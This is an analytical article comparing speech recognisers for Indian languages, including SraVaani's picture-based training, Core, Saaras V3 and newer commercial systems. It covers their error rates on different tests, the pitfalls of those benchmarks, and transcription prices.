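The newest ranking appears to be in Josh Talks' August report on Microsoft's recogniser, which has scores for 13 systems. Core is first in 14 of the 15 languages, but Gemini 3 Pro is 0.2 points ahead of it in Chhattisgarhi. Saaras V3 is second in 12. The ranking doesn't include SraVaani, Prisma, Muse Voice Transcribe or Chariot's model.

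Josh Talks published another table the same month, in its report on ElevenLabs' Scribe v2. That table leaves out Core and Maithili, so Sarvam AI's Saaras V3 comes first in 11 of 14 languages and Gemini 3 Pro in the other three.

The two reports also give different error rates for Indic Conformer. In Punjabi, its error rate is 19.1% in the ElevenLabs report, well behind Scribe v2's 13.2%, but 12.8% in the Microsoft report, slightly ahead of Scribe v2. In Malayalam, it is 28.2% in the ElevenLabs report and 20.9% in the Microsoft report. The ElevenLabs report is labelled "draft", which may explain the differences. Saaras V3 has the same scores in both reports, so the differences don't affect its comparison with Core.

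### How SraVaani learned from pictures

ARTPARK, a technology park at IISc, and the institute's SPIRE Lab released SraVaani 1.0 in August 2026. According to ARTPARK-IISc's page for an earlier version, it has about 430 million parameters, roughly a third as many as Core. Its encoder is a FastConformer like Core's, but with 17 layers instead of 32. The team trained it from scratch, so SraVaani comes closer than Indic-Transcribe to being "sovereign" in the strict sense, although Google supported the work and the team used NVIDIA's software.

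Pulikodan and colleagues trained the model in three stages. The first used 31,255 hours of speech without transcripts from Vaani, a collection in which people across India describe pictures in 105 languages. The software hid parts of each spectrogram, and the model had to pick out the hidden piece from among 50 wrong ones. Each piece covered 80 milliseconds. The probability the model gives to the right piece is:

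**p = exp(s/κ) / (exp(s/κ) + Σ exp(sⱼ/κ))**

Here s measures how similar the model's prediction is to the right piece, on a scale from −1 to 1, and each sⱼ measures how similar the prediction is to one of the wrong pieces. The constant κ is 0.1, which magnifies small differences. If s is 0.8 and every sⱼ is 0.2, p is about 89%, compared with 2% for a random guess. Training adjusts the weights to raise p, and the model improves by learning which sounds tend to follow one another, which doesn't require a transcript.

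The second stage used 11.85 million pairs, each a spoken description and the picture that prompted it, covering 16,580 hours of speech and about 287,000 pictures. An existing image model converted each picture into 576 vectors, of which the software kept 16. SraVaani's encoder, with a small temporary network on top, converted each description into 16 vectors. To score a pair, the software found the most similar picture vector for each speech vector and averaged the 16 similarities. Training raised this score for true pairs and lowered it for mismatched ones.

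This stage relies on people meaning roughly the same thing when they describe the same picture in different languages. If a Hindi speaker and a Gondi speaker both describe a picture of a well, the encoder should produce somewhat similar vectors for both, and what it later learns from Hindi transcripts may then help with Gondi. Pulikodan and colleagues point out that this stage used no new audio, so extra speech can't account for any improvement. But they don't give scores for a model trained without it, so it's unclear how much the pictures helped.

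In the third stage, SraVaani learned to produce text using 31,263 hours of transcribed speech from 24 public datasets. Indic-Transcribe had about 42 times as much audio, most of it probably weakly labelled or synthetic. Thirteen languages supply 76% of SraVaani's data, and 24 have less than an hour each.

The finished model's decoder is much smaller than Core's. At each step, it predicts a token and how many encoder vectors to skip before the next prediction, up to four (320 milliseconds of audio). Skipping saves time during long vowels and pauses.

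### SraVaani's error rates

Pulikodan and colleagues compared SraVaani with three other recognisers on eight public test sets, using plain WER. These are the averages for the 17 Indian languages in which they could compare all four:

- SraVaani 1.0: 28.4%
- Indic Conformer: 30.2%
- Saaras V3: 33.9%
- Gemini 3 Flash: 39.4%

SraVaani came first in ten of the languages, including a tie in Gujarati. In Hindi, all four systems were within a point of each other.

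Maithili, Nepali, Sanskrit and Santali account for 73% of SraVaani's lead over Saaras V3, and the evidence for some of these languages is weak. The Santali result comes from seven minutes of speech. For Nepali, the paper reports a WER of 21.5% on only one test set, Vaani. ARTPARK-IISc's page for the earlier version lists the same score, along with 26.6% and 45.8% on two other test sets that the paper leaves out.

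SraVaani also had an advantage because its training data and the test recordings came from the same collections. The team kept the two sets of recordings separate, but warns that the results could differ on speech from other sources. Plain WER adds to the advantage because it counts spelling variants as errors, which favors a model trained on the spellings used in those collections.

The best reason to use SraVaani is its coverage of the other 44 languages and dialects, which none of its three competitors officially supports. In the 32 with at least six minutes of test speech, its WER averaged 50.2%, or about one error for every two words spoken, but it still did better than all three competitors in 30 of them. WER ranged from 9.5% in Garo to 93.9% in Nyishi, both languages of north-eastern India. Garo's rate is lower than Hindi's, which is surprising for a language with under 100 hours of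 training speech. Pulikodan and colleagues suggest that related languages helped, but the test recordings may also have been unusually similar to the training ones.

A transcript with half the words wrong is useless as lesson notes, but it might still help a researcher search an archive for recordings that mention a flood or a festival. Most of these languages did not have even that kind of search before.

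### Choosing between SraVaani and Indic-Transcribe

Nobody appears to have tested SraVaani and Indic-Transcribe on the same recordings, but Saaras V3 has scores on both Vaani and Voice of India, which allows a rough indirect comparison. In Bhojpuri, SraVaani made 29% fewer errors than Saaras V3 on Vaani, and Core made 26% fewer on Voice of India. In Punjabi, SraVaani made 25% more errors than Saaras V3, while Core made about 3% fewer. The Vaani test favours SraVaani, so this comparison overstates its accuracy, and Core is probably more accurate in most languages that both cover.

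SraVaani's main advantage over Flex is that it covers more languages. If version 1.0 kept all of its predecessor's languages, it supports 40 that Flex doesn't, including Tulu and Gondi. It lacks only two languages that Flex supports, Urdu and Kashmiri, but Urdu alone has tens of millions of speakers in India.

Its developers have also published scores for several languages for which Bodhan AI has published none. SraVaani's WER is 36.4% in Sanskrit, 41.6% in Manipuri, 54.7% in Konkani and 57.3% in Santali. ARTPARK-IISc reports 48.1% for Haryanvi and 73.5% for Bhili. These error rates are high, but a school in a Bhili-speaking district can see from them that it shouldn't rely on the transcripts. It would have to test Core or Flex itself to learn whether their transcripts are reliable.

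SraVaani's biggest disadvantage is in mixed speech. Before training, its developers removed punctuation, digits and transcripts that mixed languages or scripts, so it writes a Hinglish sentence entirely in the script of the language it identifies as the main one. Core also writes in a single script, but Bodhan AI trained it for mixed speech, and Flex can keep the English words in Latin letters.

SraVaani sometimes identifies the wrong language and writes in the wrong script. Flex has the same weakness, but its users can avoid it by specifying the language. ARTPARK-IISc's sample code for SraVaani has no setting for this.

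SraVaani is easier to inspect because its training data is public. Outsiders can look up how much speech the data contains in each language (3,615 hours in Hindi, for example) and check whether a test recording was included. The model is also smaller, at about 900 MB compared with 4.6 GB for Core.

### Sarvam AI's two recognisers

Saaras V3 is the closest commercial equivalent to Flex. Its AWS listing includes romanized output, code-mixed output and translation into English. Sarvam AI's *Introducing Saaras V3* also lists speaker labels and live transcription, which Core and Flex lack.

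For live speech, Sarvam AI trained a separate encoder in which each vector depends only on earlier sound. It used chunks of varying length so that one model could work with different delays. The company announced three live settings, the fastest of which should produce its first token within 150 milliseconds. It says accuracy holds up in live use, but it describes one of the slower settings as having the lowest error rate, so the fastest setting is apparently less accurate.

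In Sarvam AI's own test, Saaras V3 had a WER of 19.3% on the ten most popular languages in IndicVoices. The company also tested English on Svarah, which has 9.6 hours of speech by 117 people from 19 states. Bodhan AI's unnamed English test also covers speakers from 19 states, so it was probably Svarah. The two organisations may therefore already have English scores that can be compared.

Sarvam Audio is the company's other recogniser. DQIndia's *Sarvam AI launches audio model for 22 Indian languages* reports that it accepts files of up to an hour in batch processing, so users don't have to split a lesson themselves. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Audio* reports that it made fewer errors than GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Flash on IndicVoices in all three transcript styles tested. Its first place on Voice of India in April is better evidence, because Sarvam AI didn't run that test.

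### Four newer commercial systems

Gnani.ai, an Indian voice-AI company, launched Prisma v2.5 in June. *Gnani Prisma v2.5* describes a hosted service for ten Indian languages and Hinglish that offers live transcription but no downloadable weights. The company claims to have trained it on more than 14 million hours of speech, about 11 times as much as Indic-Transcribe had.

*Gnani.ai Launches Prisma v2.5* (2026) reports that Prisma v2.5 ranked first in eight of nine languages on "real-world & noisy" speech, against competitors that included Saaras V3 and Scribe v2, and first in 27 of 49 evaluations overall. Gnani.ai ran the comparison itself. In *How We Benchmark ASR Models*, the company warns that an error rate "without provenance tells you almost nothing", which is a good reason to want an outside test of Prisma.

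Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe is a general system with native support for five Indian languages. IANS's *Meta launches 'Muse Voice Transcribe' with native support for five Indian languages* (2026) reports that it can separate more than 20 speakers in recordings over an hour long. It also waits longer before writing a difficult word. On 1 September it ranked first on the live-speech leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. It is the only one of the four newer systems with a ranking from an outside tester, but a rank on a general leaderboard doesn't show how well it transcribes a particular language, such as Tamil.

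Chariot, a lab founded by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, announced Chariot-1-ASR Realtime in October. Odisha Diary's *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model was more accurate than every competitor tested in the ten most spoken Indian languages. Some of those competitors had access to the whole recording before producing any text. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the Indian government launched the lab's wider Chariot-1 family in November under its national AI programme.

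In its headline, Chariot names Google and ElevenLabs and calls the others "global rivals". Whether the company tested Core or Saaras V3 is unconfirmed. This matters because a system with a 4.5% error rate in Hindi on Voice of India would beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro (4.7%) and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 (5.9%) but trail Core (3.5%) and Saaras V3 (3.8%).

Murf, which makes synthetic voices, released a speech recogniser called Finch in November. That was too late for Josh Talks' August tables, and there is no confirmed comparison between Finch and Core.

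### Why several systems can claim to be the best

Some comparisons are missing because of timing. Gnani.ai published its results in June, and Meta's ranking is from 1 September, a few days before the weights of Core and Flex came out. Only Chariot and Murf announced their systems late enough to have tested the released models.

The choice of languages also changes the averages. On the ten most spoken scheduled languages in Voice of India, Core averages 7.6% and Saaras V3 averages 8.7%, and Core does better in every one. Core's average over all 15 languages is also 8.7%, so comparing that figure with Saaras V3's ten-language average would make the two look equally accurate. Humyn Labs' BRIDGE test combines Indian languages with Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese, so a system's overall rank on it may depend little on its accuracy in Indian languages.

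Tests and scoring methods matter even more. Saaras V3's average error rate is 10.1% on Voice of India, 19.3% in Sarvam AI's test and 33.9% in the SraVaani paper. These averages cover different languages, and only Voice of India accepts alternative spellings. Since the same system's error rate can more than triple between tests, a rate of 15% on one company's website and 20% on another's doesn't show which system is better.

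The ranking of systems can also depend on the subject of the recordings. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) reports that Google's Speech-to-Text did best on farming speech in Hindi, with a WER of 16.2%, and in Telugu, with 33.2%. In Odia its WER was 70.7%, and a Microsoft system that first separated the speakers had the lowest, at 35.1%. Sarvam AI's recogniser had a WER of 46.5% in Telugu, but 32.5% on a measure that gives farming terms more weight. An advice line for farmers might reasonably prefer it to a system with a slightly lower overall WER.

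A live system has to commit to a word before it receives the rest of the sentence, so Chariot's claim is impressive if it holds up, but it is not implausible. Josh Talks tested live and ordinary versions of Microsoft's recogniser, and the live one had the lower error rate in six of eight languages, including Bengali (13.6%, compared with 23.3%). Whether a system is live is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy, though the two versions may well be different models, so the result doesn't show that having less of a sentence helps. A fair comparison of live systems would also report their delays, since a system that waits two seconds has an easier task than one that waits a fifth of a second.

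Two systems with the same error rate can also make very different mistakes. In 3,290 clips, Microsoft's ordinary recogniser wrote a clock time that nobody had said. It turned the Bengali for "two calls" into "2:00" and the Hindi for "seven, eight o'clock" into "7:08". Six other systems never did this on the same clips. In 403 clips, Scribe v2 replaced an English word with one in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Japanese or Thai. Bodhan AI hasn't published a similar analysis for Flex, whose mixed mode also turns spoken numbers into digits.

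### What the price difference buys

Bodhan AI would transcribe the 10,000-hour archive of lessons for ₹60,000. Sarvam AI would charge ₹300,000 at its listed price, or ₹450,000 for Sarvam Audio with speaker labels. For a single teacher recorded in Hindi, Core is cheaper and slightly more accurate.

Paying more for Sarvam Audio makes more sense for a recorded panel discussion, because it can process the whole hour and label the speakers for ₹45. Core needs a separate diarization program and someone to reassemble the text. Using Core saves ₹39 per hour of audio, which would soon cover a developer's time for a large archive, but not for a dozen meetings.

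For a company that needs captions during phone calls, Saaras V3 is the live system with the strongest public evidence for Indian languages, but its Voice of India scores don't show how much accuracy it loses in its fastest setting. The company could record a few hundred of its own calls, have native speakers transcribe them, and test the candidate systems on the recordings.
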